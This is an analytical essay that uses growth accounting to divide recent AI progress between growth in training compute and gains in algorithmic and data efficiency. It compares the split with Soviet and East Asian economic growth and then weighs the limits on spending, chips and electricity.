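Estimates of algorithmic progress that use different data differ by more than a factor of ten. According to MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), the standard earlier estimate is that compute requirements fell about threefold a year between 2012 and 2023. That estimate, which Anson Ho and other researchers published in 2024, covers mainly pretraining, so it misses most of the gains from later stages of training.

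The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on risks from advanced AI, reports a much faster rate for models from 2023 to 2025, 16-fold to 60-fold a year. This estimate doesn't need a value for k. MIRI's article sets a series of score levels on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks. For each level, it finds the first model to reach that score and each later model that reached it with less compute than any before. The slope of a line through these models shows how fast the compute requirement fell. A weighted average of the slopes gives about 60-fold a year, and the median gives 16-fold.

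The Chinese company Alibaba released Qwen3-30B-A3B about seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B. The newer model outperformed the older one with roughly a tenth of the training compute. At that pace, the training compute needed for a given level of performance would fall about 40-fold in a year. But the newer model is a reasoning model that writes much more text for each answer, so it costs more to run despite being smaller. Some of the apparent saving in training compute has therefore moved to running the model. In growth accounting terms, the compute used to run the model is an omitted input, so its contribution is included in the residual, which here is the estimate of efficiency gains.

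A critic of the estimate objected that it relied on two models, Meta's Llama 3.1-405B and xAI's Grok 3, whose developers had used a great deal of compute to make up for inefficient methods. A later model can match such a model with much less compute without improving much on the best methods of the time. This clearly happened with Grok 3. It was the first model in the data to reach a score of 45, and about a week later Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached it with far less compute, a difference too large to be explained by one week of discoveries.

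Removing the two models changes the result only a little. The weighted average falls from 57-fold to 44-fold and the median stays at 16-fold, and the critic withdrew the claim that they drove the estimate. The spread between score levels is a more serious problem. The requirement fell twofold a year at one level and 30,000-fold at another, and measurements of a single underlying rate should agree better than that. The article's overall estimate is 20-fold, with an 80% chance that the true figure lies between 2 and 200.

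Even a perfect measurement of this kind would probably be too high for the stall argument, because a developer who is catching up can train on the outputs of a stronger model and already knows that the goal is achievable. The developer of the world's best model has neither advantage. Catch-up growth in an economy differs from growth at the frontier in the same way.

### The split on professional tasks

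Benchmark scores may not show what compute and efficiency contribute to useful work. Merali (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, studied these contributions by giving realistic tasks to more than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers. Some worked alone, and the others each used one of 13 language models. The tasks took about 26 minutes on average, and experienced professionals graded the results.

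People worked faster with newer models, by about 8% for each year of model progress. Merali then divided this gain:

1. A regression of the logarithm of task time on the model's release date gives a total fall of 0.083 a year.
2. A separate regression on training compute gives a fall of 0.061 for every tenfold increase.
3. Training compute grew about 6.1-fold a year across these models, or 0.79 of a tenfold increase, so compute contributed about 0.048 a year.
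4. The remaining 0.035 goes to better methods, along with anything else that improved over time, such as users' skill with AI. Merali calls it "effectively the Solow residual of AI production".

In the headline result, compute supplied 56% of the gain and efficiency 44%. (The figures in the steps give 58% and 42%, as the discussion section reports.) Compute grew 6.1-fold a year, so this split implies that efficiency grew about fourfold a year.

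This agrees well with the benchmark estimates, but the agreement may be luck. The p-value for the effect of compute is about 0.31, so if compute had no effect, chance would still produce an estimate at least this large in nearly a third of such experiments. By a rough calculation from that p-value, the data are compatible with compute having contributed anything from none to all of the gain. The second regression also doesn't hold the release date fixed, so its estimate of compute's effect may include some of the benefit of newer methods.

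The split also depends on which output Merali measures. When the models did the analytical tasks by themselves, a tenfold increase in compute raised their grades by half a point on a seven-point scale. When people did the same tasks with a model's help, their grades stayed at around 4.35 however much compute had gone into the model. The best models scored between 5 and 6 on their own, so people were making the models' work worse. Because the users limited the quality of the assisted work, an economist who measured only that quality would conclude that larger training runs had achieved nothing.

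The table sets the estimates side by side. The shares in the first three rows assume that compute grows fourfold a year.

| Estimate | Models | What it measures | Yearly gain in efficiency | Compute's share of growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and others, 2024 | 2012–2023 | Mainly pretraining | 3× | 56% |
| Ho and colleagues | Up to 2025 | Progress in record capability scores | 6× (range 1–50×) | 44% (range 26–100%) |
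| MIRI | 2023–2025 | Catching up with earlier models | 16–60× | 25–33% |
| Merali | 13 models since late 2022 | Time saved on professional tasks | About 4× | 56–58% |

If we exclude the catch-up estimate, which measures something else, compute and efficiency each supplied roughly half of the growth. I put little weight on the difference between 44% and 56%.

### Anthropic's figures for 2026

All of these estimates depend on how much compute went into each model, which the leading companies usually keep secret, so outsiders guess. *over eight months of progress in two analyzing the mythos* quotes a guess by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, inferred from Anthropic's total supply of compute, that the company trained its Mythos model with about 10^27 operations.

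In December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's record of pretraining loss over time in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that set new records, with fewer than 10^26 operations. Kaplan attributes this to rapid progress in algorithms. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a series of forum comments, points out that the 10^26 figure includes the later stages of training. *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, reports that Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, said much of the recent gain in capability came from better algorithms and that outsiders had generally overestimated how much compute Claude needed.

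Such overestimates make efficiency growth look slower than it is. Suppose outsiders' compute estimates were right two years ago but are now three times too high. If measured growth was fourfold a year for compute and sixfold for efficiency, the true rates would be about 2.3-fold and 10-fold, because the capability scores, and so the 24-fold annual total, stay the same. Compute's share of progress would fall from 44% to 26%.

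Unlike outsiders, Anthropic knows how much compute it uses, so these statements are good evidence that better methods have recently contributed a great deal. But it is hard to work out from them what share of progress those methods account for. "Most" models could exclude the largest ones, so Greenblatt's guess about Mythos may still be right. And 10^26 is only an upper limit. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) quotes the business professor Ethan Mollick, who had heard from Anthropic that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was also below that level and that future models would be much bigger. Training compute could have stayed flat since then or grown several times over without exceeding the limit. Anthropic also believes that it trains models more efficiently than its competitors. If so, its split between compute and efficiency would not apply to the whole industry.

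Josh You estimates in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic spent $433 million on compute and infrastructure in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. Much of this compute serves customers, but researchers use some of it for experiments that lead to better methods. The accounts count only the compute used to train a released model, so they attribute the results of those experiments to efficiency. If they counted the experiments as an input, inputs would explain a larger share of progress, as they did for Soviet growth when economists counted schooling.

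### Similar splits in other fields

The researcher Ege Erdil noticed that resources and efficiency contribute comparable amounts to progress in several unrelated fields. In computer vision, Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu attributed 60% of the improvement between 2012 and 2022 to more compute and data, and 40% to better algorithms.

Chess programs allow a cleaner comparison, because anyone can run a new program on an old computer. In 1997, when IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, programs on consumer hardware had a rating of about 2500. Stockfish 8, a much later program, would have reached about 3000 on the same hardware and reached about 3400 on a computer from 2015. Better software therefore added 500 points and better hardware 400. (The order of the changes matters. Someone who first moved the old program to new hardware might get a different split.)

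Erdil's other examples are fast-growing economies. Growth-accounting studies of China and India often attribute about half of the growth in output per worker to capital and half to total factor productivity, though more pessimistic studies of China attribute 75% to capital.

He offers a model of why this might happen. Performance is the product of two factors, resources and efficiency, so its growth rate is the sum of theirs. Each factor grows according to

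g_i = θ_i·F_i^(−β_i)·I_i^(λ_i)

F_i is the level of the factor, I_i is the investment in it, and θ_i is a constant. A higher β_i means improvements get harder more quickly as the factor improves. A higher λ_i means progress responds more to extra investment at a given time.

Now suppose that the total budget grows at a steady rate g, and that whoever controls it divides it so as to make progress as fast as possible. If everything grows exponentially, spending on each factor must also grow at rate g. For a factor's growth rate to stay constant, the boost from rising investment has to cancel the growing difficulty exactly, so β_i·g_i = λ_i·g, and

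g_i = (λ_i/β_i)·g

Each factor therefore contributes in proportion to λ_i/β_i, its return to investment. This ratio is 1 for something that simply accumulates as people pay for it, such as machines. If the ratio for efficiency is also about 1, compute and efficiency contribute about equally.

The model explains the even split only if these ratios are similar, and Erdil acknowledges that there is no good reason to expect this in advance. The model's fit with the available estimates is mixed. One estimate for computer vision puts the ratio for efficiency at about 2.5. If the ratio for resources is 1, efficiency should have supplied 71% of the progress, but Erdil and Besiroglu measured 40%.

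Many other splits are uneven. Solow credited technology with 80% of the long-term rise in American income per person, and Young credited it with none of Singapore's growth. The assumption that somebody divides the budget well fails for Soviet planners, who kept building machines that had no workers to run them. That assumption is more plausible for an AI company that can spend its next dollar on either a larger training run or more experiments. The pattern makes a roughly even split in AI less surprising, but it is weak evidence that the split is even.

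In the model, resources and efficiency both grow at rates proportional to g, the growth rate of the budget. If the budget stops growing, efficiency growth fades too, because improvements keep getting harder and spending no longer rises to compensate. An AI company that owed half its progress to efficiency could not count on that half continuing once its budget stopped growing.

### AI compared with the Soviet Union

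Total factor productivity supplied 28% of Soviet growth in the 1950s and 29% in the 1960s, by Ofer's figures. In AI, efficiency has supplied 44% of the growth in effective compute if efficiency grows threefold a year, and 56% if it grows sixfold. This is closer to Japan's boom, when rising productivity supplied nearly half of the growth.

The difference affects how much progress would slow if inputs stopped growing. If Soviet inputs had stopped growing in the 1960s and productivity had continued as before, growth would have fallen from 5.2% a year to 1.5%, a loss of about 70%. By Ho and colleagues' figures, AI capability would still rise about 0.3 units a year with constant training compute, compared with 0.55 now, a loss of less than half. Given their uncertainty about k, the figure could be anywhere from 0.1 to 0.5. The calculation also assumes that researchers would keep finding better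 methods at the old pace, but Erdil's model suggests they would not do so for long without a growing budget.

A healthy split between compute and efficiency is a weak guide to future progress if it can change quickly. According to the CIA's 1967 study, productivity supplied 43% of Soviet growth in the late 1950s, almost the same share as efficiency has in AI progress at the threefold estimate. A few years later it supplied 13%. By Ofer's accounts, slower productivity growth later reduced Soviet growth more than slower growth in inputs did. A forecaster who watches only the supply of chips could miss an AI slowdown that begins with slower improvement in methods.

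## What the efficiency estimate contains

OpenAI released GPT-2 almost six years before the Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeek-V3. If efficiency rose tenfold a year in between, DeepSeek's methods needed about a millionth of the compute that GPT-2's methods needed to reach the same performance. Anson Ho of Epoch AI thinks tenfold a year is roughly right for recent progress, but finds a millionfold gain hard to believe because the two models' designs are not very different.

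Economists had similar doubts about estimates of Soviet and Asian productivity, which depended on the inputs they counted and the production function they assumed. Ho offers two explanations for AI's measured efficiency gains. Some methods save more compute as training runs get larger, so growth in compute makes them look better. Much of the rest may come from better data, which companies pay for much as they pay for chips. In either case, part of the efficiency residual would actually be growth in inputs.

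### Methods that save more in larger runs

Davidson's hypothetical method saves 1.1-fold in a training run of 10^20 operations and fourfold in one of 10^25. If the saving rises smoothly in between, it grows 29% with each tenfold increase in compute. A developer adopts the method, then makes its training runs ten times larger every year and changes nothing else:

| Year | Training compute | Saving compared with the old method |
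|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^20 | 1.1× |
| 1 | 10^21 | 1.4× |
| 2 | 10^22 | 1.8× |
| 3 | 10^23 | 2.4× |
| 4 | 10^24 | 3.1× |
| 5 | 10^25 | 4.0× |

The developer made only one discovery, in year 0, and it improved efficiency by 10% at the time. Yet an analyst who compares each year's model with the old method will report that algorithmic efficiency grew 29% a year for five years. If compute had stopped growing in year 2, the saving would have stayed at a factor of 1.8, and the analyst would have reported that algorithmic progress had stopped too.

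In general, if the saving is proportional to F^s, where F is training compute, then

measured g_A = g_new + s·g_F

Here g_new is the growth in efficiency from new discoveries, and s is about 0.11 in the example. When compute stops growing, growth in effective compute falls by g_F plus the s·g_F that analysts had been counting as efficiency.

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) gets a stronger result from a different model, in which investment in compute also drives the research that produces better methods, and the growth of time horizons is proportional to the growth of compute. Halving the growth of compute would then halve the growth of time horizons, with no independent efficiency term to reduce the effect.

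### Transformers compared with the older design

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues investigated how much real progress works like the made-up example. They wanted to explain the earlier estimate that language models became about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023, or close to threefold a year.

The researchers began with a small modern language model and undid one improvement at a time, measuring how much more compute the model needed to reach the same loss. Most of the improvements reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of 2. Multiplying the separate effects of four of them gives a saving of 3.55×, but undoing all four together increased the compute needed by a factor of only 1.33. The parts of a modern model work together, so removing one alone does extra damage. Even with generous allowances for improvements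 the researchers could not test, such as better data, the total saving at this small scale was about 76-fold.

They then compared two designs at many sizes. Before 2017, researchers usually built language models as LSTMs (long short-term memory networks), which read text one word at a time. The Transformer, the basis of nearly all current language models, can process a whole passage at once during training. For each design, Gundlach and colleagues fitted the formula

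loss = 1.9 + B·F^(−a)

where 1.9 is the floor and B and a depend on the design. A larger a means that extra compute reduces the loss faster. They found a = 0.067 for LSTMs and 0.093 for Transformers. To match a Transformer, an LSTM therefore needs compute that rises as the 1.39 power of the Transformer's (0.093 divided by 0.067). This makes s about 0.39, so each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the Transformer's advantage by about 2.4. The Transformer's later refinements hardly changed a at all.

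The other scale-dependent change corrected a mistake. A developer can spend extra compute on a larger model or on more text, and an influential 2020 paper recommended spending most of it on size. In 2022 DeepMind's Chinchilla paper showed that developers should increase both about equally. By the formula that Gundlach and colleagues derive, the correction saves a factor of 1.2 at 10^20 operations, 3.4 at 10^22 and about 46 at 10^25. (The last figure is rather artificial, because no company would have followed the bad advice that far.)

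When the estimates are extrapolated to typical 2023 training runs of about 10^22 operations, the Transformer reduces the compute needed by a factor of 352 and the Chinchilla correction by a factor of 3.7. Everything else contributes a factor of 2.6, and together the factors multiply to about 3,360. The Transformer and the Chinchilla correction, whose gains depend on scale, account for 88% of the total gain measured in logarithms.

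The total efficiency gain is much less certain than the share of it that depends on scale. When Gundlach and colleagues varied the gap between the two exponents by 25% in each direction, keeping the measured result at 10^16 operations fixed, the total ranged from 485-fold to 35,860-fold. If the other improvements still contribute 2.6-fold, the scale-dependent share ranges only from 85% to 91%. A cruder test, which also lets the curves depart from the measured losses, gives totals from 17-fold to 2.16 million-fold, but the share is still at least 66%.

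None of these tests would reveal a curve that bends beyond the range of the experiments. Epoch AI objects that an earlier version of the paper extrapolated across five orders of magnitude, and that scale dependence may change with scale. The experiments could also understate how well LSTMs can perform, because researchers have spent years tuning large Transformers and hardly any time tuning large LSTMs.

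The 88% also can't be attributed entirely to growth in compute. At 2017 compute levels, the modern Transformer was already about 77 times as efficient as the LSTM, which is a large discovery. At 2023 levels, it was about 1,700 times as efficient, excluding mixture-of-experts, a later design that uses only part of the network for each word. In logarithms, 58% of the 2023 advantage was available at the 2017 scale, and the other 42% appeared because training runs grew.

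### How the baseline changes the growth rate

The measured growth rate also depends on which older method the analyst uses for comparison. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a developer who trains a larger mixture-of-experts model every year without inventing anything. The models' efficiency rises 63% a year relative to LSTMs, but it stays at twice that of ordinary Transformers, so the growth rate measured against Transformers is zero.

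Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* makes the same point by holding compute fixed. In the earlier version of Gundlach and colleagues' paper, the total gain was 21,400-fold along the path that compute actually took, but would have been 155-fold at a constant 10^18 operations. That lengthens the doubling time of efficiency from about 7 months to 13. Most of the 155-fold gain comes from the switch to Transformers, so progress at that scale has been much slower since then.

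Scale dependence may also be more common than the paper assumes. The paper treats mixture-of-experts as a constant twofold saving, but Forethought cites one study that found a sevenfold saving at 10^22 operations and another that found a twentyfold saving at 10^20. The two estimates differ widely, but both studies found that the saving grew with compute.

Future efficiency gains won't necessarily be slower when compute is fixed. Forethought points out that if larger runs make new methods worthwhile, there may be many undiscovered methods that work at today's scale but were useless at the old one. The past rate at 10^18 operations is then a poor guide to the rate at 10^27, which could be higher or lower.

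### Measuring progress over months

Davidson agrees that scale dependence inflates measured efficiency but thinks the effect is small when companies do the measuring. He asks whether AI progress could accelerate with a fixed supply of computing power once AI does the research. Like the stall argument, this depends on how fast efficiency would grow if training compute stopped growing.

He illustrates the measurement with invented figures. A company trains its best model with 10^25 operations in 2025 and its successor with 3 × 10^25 in 2026. It then estimates how much compute the 2025 methods would have needed to match the new model. If they would have needed 10^26 operations, the company reports a 3.3-fold gain in efficiency. To remove the effect of the larger run, it should use the new methods to train a model with only 10^25 operations, then estimate what the 2025 methods would have needed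 to match that smaller model. If they would have needed 2.5 × 10^25, the gain is 2.5-fold. Measured in logarithms, this gain is about a quarter smaller than the first.

The bias stays modest because the company measures each new gain against its latest methods. Once it uses Transformers, their growing lead over LSTMs no longer counts as progress, because last year's scaling curve already includes it. Only methods discovered since the last measurement can inflate the result, and their effect is limited because compute grows much less over a few months than over a decade. National statisticians regularly update the prices they use to calculate growth for a similar reason.

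Davidson is guessing about how companies measure, and he asks them to publish the figures that would show the size of the bias. His reply also applies less well to outside estimates that cover many years, such as the threefold figure for 2012 to 2023. The LSTM problem affects Ho and colleagues' sixfold estimate less, because they estimate the effect of compute from families of Transformers. Their estimate could still miss newer methods that make compute more productive. If it did, extra compute should have helped the later Llama models more than the earlier ones, but in their data it helped the Llama 3.1 models least. This evidence is weak because it comes from only three families.

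Most of the evidence for scale dependence concerns pretraining loss, which, as Kaplan notes, does not depend on reinforcement learning, a later stage in which developers reward a model for good results on tasks such as science problems and programming. Forethought thinks reinforcement learning probably depends on scale too, since a model that never solves a problem gets no reward to learn from, but it found no conclusive evidence. Holding training compute fixed could therefore affect the newer gains from reinforcement learning a lot or hardly at all.

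### Better data as an input

Better data may account for more of recent efficiency growth than any change to the models. In September 2026 two researchers published an experiment that separates the two. For the years from 2019 to 2025, they took a publicly known recipe for building a model and a public collection of training text from each year. They trained models on combinations of the two, using up to 10^19 operations, and tested them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. (They couldn't compare losses, because some text is easier to predict than other text.)

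At 10^19 operations, replacing the 2019 data with the 2025 data cut the compute needed by a factor of 12.0, and replacing the 2019 recipe with the 2025 one cut it by a factor of 3.7. On a log scale, data accounted for 66% of the two gains combined. The newest data and recipe together improved efficiency by 1.57× a year, or about 15-fold over six years. That is less than the 44-fold gain expected if the two separate gains multiplied, and far less than the 729-fold gain that threefold annual improvement would produce.

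Steven Byrnes reaches a similar split with a rougher method in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*. Training GPT-2 cost about $43,000 in 2019, and seven years later a small project called nanochat matched it for $73, roughly 600 times less. Byrnes guesses that this reduction combines 6× from cheaper hardware, 5× from better learning algorithms, 2.5× from more efficient use of the chips, and 8× from better data. By these estimates, efficiency excluding hardware improved 100-fold, or 1.9× a year, and better data accounts for 45% of that gain on a log scale. Byrnes offers this only as a plausibility check, so its agreement with the experiment shouldn't be given too much weight.

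Nanochat is part of Byrnes's wider breakdown of efficiency gains. He thinks that changes to the core learning algorithm, apart from Transformers and the Chinchilla correction, have probably improved efficiency less than tenfold since 2018. Methods for handling long documents matter too, but he can't quantify their effect. Gains from better use of chips are limited, because a chip can't be busy more than 100% of the time. The remaining categories are better data and new abilities that don't fit on an efficiency scale, such as working with images.

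Some companies may also double-count the work of keeping more chips busy, as both a gain in efficiency and growth in compute. In Byrnes's example, Anthropic's engineers raise the use of its chips from 40% back to 60% after an expansion, which could look like a 1.5-fold gain in efficiency.

Whether better data counts as an input depends on how it is produced. When a company pays experts to write solutions to hard problems, the data resembles schooling in the Soviet accounts, because getting more of it takes more money and labour. Epoch AI reports that Surge AI, which sells training data, had more than $1 billion in revenue by August 2025, and that OpenAI and Anthropic were spending billions on data. A better filter for web pages is more like an invention, because a company can reuse it on the next crawl at little cost.

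Training a model on synthetic data, which another model writes, often draws on the compute used to train that other model. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, a small model that learned from a larger one called BERT. It kept 97% of BERT's abilities with about 3% of the training compute. An analyst who counts only DistilBERT's compute will see a gain in efficiency of more than thirtyfold, but that count leaves out the compute used to train BERT.

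By this test, the 12-fold gain in the 2026 experiment is mostly a gain in efficiency. The researchers did not buy expert data or generate synthetic data, and they selected most of their collections from the same web crawl. Even the 2019 collection, with about 9 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), was roughly large enough for runs of this size. The later collections helped mainly because their text was better chosen. Gains from better selection can't continue forever either, because the supply of text is limited.

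*Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (Beren, 2025) describes progress from 2022 to 2024 as largely the scaling up of models and data, with algorithms starting to contribute more afterwards. It attributes even the success of reinforcement learning partly to better data, which had produced models good enough to earn some reward from the start. Gundlach and colleagues did not test the effect of data, and Fogelson has said they do not claim that data accounts for the gap between their total and the earlier estimate.

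### What small runs can show about large ones

The largest runs in the data experiment used 10^19 operations, at most about a ten-millionth of what the biggest commercial runs use, so some findings probably don't carry over to commercial scale. A small model can learn from only a limited amount of text, so it benefits from careful selection, but a large one needs so much text that strict filtering would mean training on the same pages many times. Forethought cites a paper that found the benefit of filtering shrinks as compute grows, until it is best not to filter at all.

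Small runs probably understate the value of better model designs. Many changes since 2019 prevent large training runs from failing or running out of memory, and a small run would have finished without them. In larger experiments, data might therefore account for a smaller share of the efficiency gains. But small runs can also overstate the value of some ideas. Epoch AI quotes Alex Paino, who worked on OpenAI's GPT-4.5, saying that many "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale."

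These biases don't all point the same way, and nobody has published a comparable experiment at the scale of a leading model. The small runs are good evidence that data matters a great deal, but not that it accounts for two-thirds of efficiency growth at that scale.

### How input-driven AI progress looks

The choice of what to count as an input makes a large difference to the split. If compute grows fourfold a year, inputs supply these shares of the growth in effective compute:

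| What counts as an input | Efficiency grows 3× a year (2012–2023) | Efficiency grows 6× a year (recent models) |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 56% | 44% |
| Training compute and the Transformer's growing advantage after 2017 | 67% | Does not apply |
| Training compute and better data | 85% | 81% |

The middle row spreads the increase from 77-fold to 1,700-fold over the whole period. The bottom row assumes that the 66% share from small runs holds everywhere and that all better data counts as an input.

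Inputs supplied about 72% of Soviet growth in the 1950s, according to Ofer's accounts. Over the longer period, accounting for scale dependence moves AI's split between inputs and efficiency from one like Japan's most of the way to the Soviet one. Treating all better data as an input raises AI's input share above the Soviet level, but this probably goes too far, because better selection of existing text is more like an invention than an extra machine.

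Recent progress looks less dependent on training compute. In February 2026 Epoch AI observed that capabilities had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute. If the gains had come only from scaling up old methods, they would have stopped. Kaplan has also said that algorithms have driven most recent progress. However, companies were also buying more expert data and running more experiments during those years, and the usual accounts don't count either as an input. AI companies could probably keep improving their models for some time without more training compute, but much less is known about how they would do if their total spending stopped growing.

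## How long compute, data and spending can keep growing

By most estimates, about half of recent AI progress came from more compute. The argument for a stall is that this can't continue, because each added unit of compute helps less than the one before and the supply can't keep growing as fast as it has. Returns to compute do diminish, but they did so throughout that progress too. Growth in the supply probably will slow, though when it does depends on how much money AI earns.

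### Diminishing returns from the beginning

In a scaling law, the reducible loss (the part above the floor) is proportional to C^(−κ), where C is training compute. Halving it takes 2^(1/κ) times as much compute. If κ is 0.05, an early estimate for language models, that is about a million (2^20) times as much.

The exponent of 0.05 is only illustrative, and small changes in it matter a great deal. Lu (2026), in *Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings*, uses 0.063 as an example, and Gundlach and colleagues measured 0.093 for small Transformers. The last two columns assume that methods don't improve:

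| Exponent κ | Loss removed by doubling compute | Compute needed to halve the reducible loss | Years if compute grows 4× a year | Years if it grows 1.4× a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 3.4% | 1,000,000× | 10 | 41 |
| 0.063 | 4.3% | 60,000× | 8 | 33 |
| 0.093 | 6.2% | 1,700× | 5 | 22 |

If compute grows fourfold every year, it increases about a millionfold in a decade. With a scaling exponent κ of 0.05, the reducible loss then falls about 7% a year. Exponential growth in compute made progress steady, and better methods made it faster.

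Lu also considers a developer whose yearly budget of power and time never grows. With κ at 0.063, the reducible loss falls 14% in ten years if efficiency stays the same, and 31% if it doubles every 16 months. Efficiency here includes better chips as well as better methods.

In November 2024, after reports that a large new OpenAI model had disappointed the company, the economist Scott Sumner argued on Econlib that more data brings severely diminishing returns. He wrote that someone who has absorbed ten good economics textbooks would probably not even double their knowledge by reading a hundred more. The writer Gwern replied that "the returns have always diminished, right from the start." Returns that fall faster than the scaling curves predict would be bad news for developers.

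The pretraining losses of OpenAI's models, however, have recently fallen faster. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) reports these losses for models since GPT-3.5, measured on a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) fits two straight lines to them. On those lines, the loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast.

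More chips can't explain this speed-up, because on an unchanged scaling curve, a company whose effective compute had been tripling every year would need it to grow more than 2,000-fold a year (3 to the seventh power). Either methods improved very quickly, or extra compute began to reduce the loss by more than it used to. The fast period covers less than a year and only a few models, so it may not last, but it shows that diminishing returns to compute don't prevent progress from speeding up.

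### The ceiling on spending

Compute grows for two reasons:

growth in compute = growth in spending × growth in compute per dollar

*From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind paper (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), puts the first factor at about 2.5 a year over the past decade and the second at about 1.5. Multiplied together, they give roughly the fourfold yearly growth in the largest training runs.

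Spending can't grow 2.5-fold a year for long, because it would soon exceed everything the economy produces. Singapore's investment share levelled off at around 40% because of a similar limit. Once AI spending is a constant share of output, it grows only as fast as the economy. If each year the economy grows 3% and compute per dollar grows 1.4-fold, compute grows about 1.44-fold.

Nesov (2025), in *Slowdown After 2028*, worked out when this might happen. These are his estimates for the largest training systems:

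| Year | Chips | Cost of the system | Operations in one training run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 24,000 A100s | Not estimated | 2 × 10^25 |
| 2024 | 100,000 H100s | $4–5 billion | 3 × 10^26 |
| 2026 | 400,000–500,000 Blackwells | $22–28 billion | 4 × 10^27 |
| 2028 | Not estimated | $140 billion | 5 × 10^28 |

At the same pace, a system in 2030 would cost $770 billion. Nesov thinks nobody will pay for it unless AI has become a transformative commercial success by then. Otherwise, spending would level off and compute would grow only as fast as hardware improves, about 1.4-fold a year. Compute would have risen about 2,000-fold between 2022 and 2028, and the next 2,000-fold rise would take until about 2050.

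One commenter on the post thought this too pessimistic because chip factories would keep expanding. The commenter expected compute to grow 1.56-fold a year, which would shorten the second 2,000-fold rise from about 22 years to 17. Chip designers such as Nvidia could also cut their profit margins. Nesov replied that even eliminating the margins would lower the cost of a system by at most 60%, a reduction that hardware improvement would achieve in less than three years.

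Training runs seem to be well behind Nesov's timetable. Anthropic trained most of its 2026 models with fewer than 10^26 operations, a fortieth of what he expected the largest systems to be capable of that year. Even if its biggest models used 10^27, the system he describes for 2028 could train models with 50 times as much compute. If spending stopped growing, training runs could therefore still grow for a while, though companies also need their chips to serve customers and run experiments.

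Spending has kept rising quickly. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) adds up capital spending at Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft, including some unrelated to AI, such as part of Amazon's. The four companies spent more than $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier, and expect to spend $720–740 billion for the full year. They spent about $250 billion in 2024, so their spending has grown about 1.7-fold a year. If it grew 2.5-fold a year from now on, it would reach about $28 trillion in 2030, close to the current annual output of the United States.

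Fitzgerald thinks the companies are likely to spend a trillion dollars in 2027. This would be a record in dollars, but spending growth would slow to about 37%. Because each dollar would buy 1.4 or 1.5 times as much compute as the year before, the amount of new compute they buy would roughly double in a year instead of quadrupling. The companies have promised large increases for 2027 without giving a total, so spending could be higher.

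The four companies are also running short of spare cash. In the year to September 2026 they had $62 billion left after capital spending, 70% less than a year earlier. In the third quarter, Amazon, Google and Meta each spent more cash than their businesses brought in. Google has committed to $924 billion of future purchases, plus $152 billion of leases and other obligations. Such commitments make a sudden stop in spending less likely, but to keep increasing it at this rate, the companies will have to borrow more, find new investors or earn much more from AI.

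AI developers can also take a larger share of the chips that already exist. According to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI used 20–30% of the world's AI compute in 2025. They could increase their compute three- to fivefold without growth in the total if they could outbid everyone else. This gain can happen only once, like Singapore's rise in employment.

### Chips and electricity

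Companies can buy compute only as fast as suppliers can deliver it. Microsoft cut its planned spending for 2026 by $5 billion because other companies were late in delivering computing capacity. Nvidia announced its Rubin Ultra system for 2027, but Nesov expected most of the installation to be finished only in 2029 (*Vladimir Nesov's Shortform*).

AI has grown partly by taking chip-making capacity from other products. A commenter on Nesov's slowdown post estimated that AI used only 5–10% of the most advanced capacity at TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the leading AI chips. Once there is no more capacity to take from other products, the supply of AI chips can grow only as fast as manufacturers build new factories. Another commenter expected this limit to become a problem around 2028.

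Epoch AI reports that the computing capacity of the largest data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, or grown 3.3-fold a year. It also finds that demand for the text that AI models produce seems to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce it. This is good for revenue, but training runs have to compete with paying customers for chips.

The need for electricity depends on energy efficiency as well. Lu writes this as

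energy = compute / efficiency

If the largest data centre's capacity grows 3.3-fold a year and chips do 1.4 times as much work per unit of energy, its power use grows about 2.3-fold. At that rate, a ten-gigawatt site would follow a one-gigawatt site in less than three years. Companies can spread training over several sites, which makes it easier to find grid connections but doesn't reduce the total power they need. Bengio and colleagues name energy and data as bottlenecks that could slow progress or bring it to a plateau by 2030.

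### Whether AI can pay for more compute

In the Soviet Union, new machines eventually added little because there were no workers free to run them. Computers may avoid this problem if AI can do the work itself. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, use a Cobb-Douglas function in which labour includes both people and AI systems that can replace them. Investment can then add workers as well as machines, so diminishing returns never set in. With no technical progress and nothing wearing out, their equations give a long-run growth rate of

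g = B·s / c^0.7

Here s is the share of output invested, c is the cost of an AI system that does one person's work, 0.7 is the weight of labour, and B is a constant. If the investment share is 20% and an AI worker costs $15,000, the American economy would grow 30% a year. The $15,000 comes from 2023 chip prices and a rough estimate of how much computing the human brain does. At $150,000, growth would be 6%.

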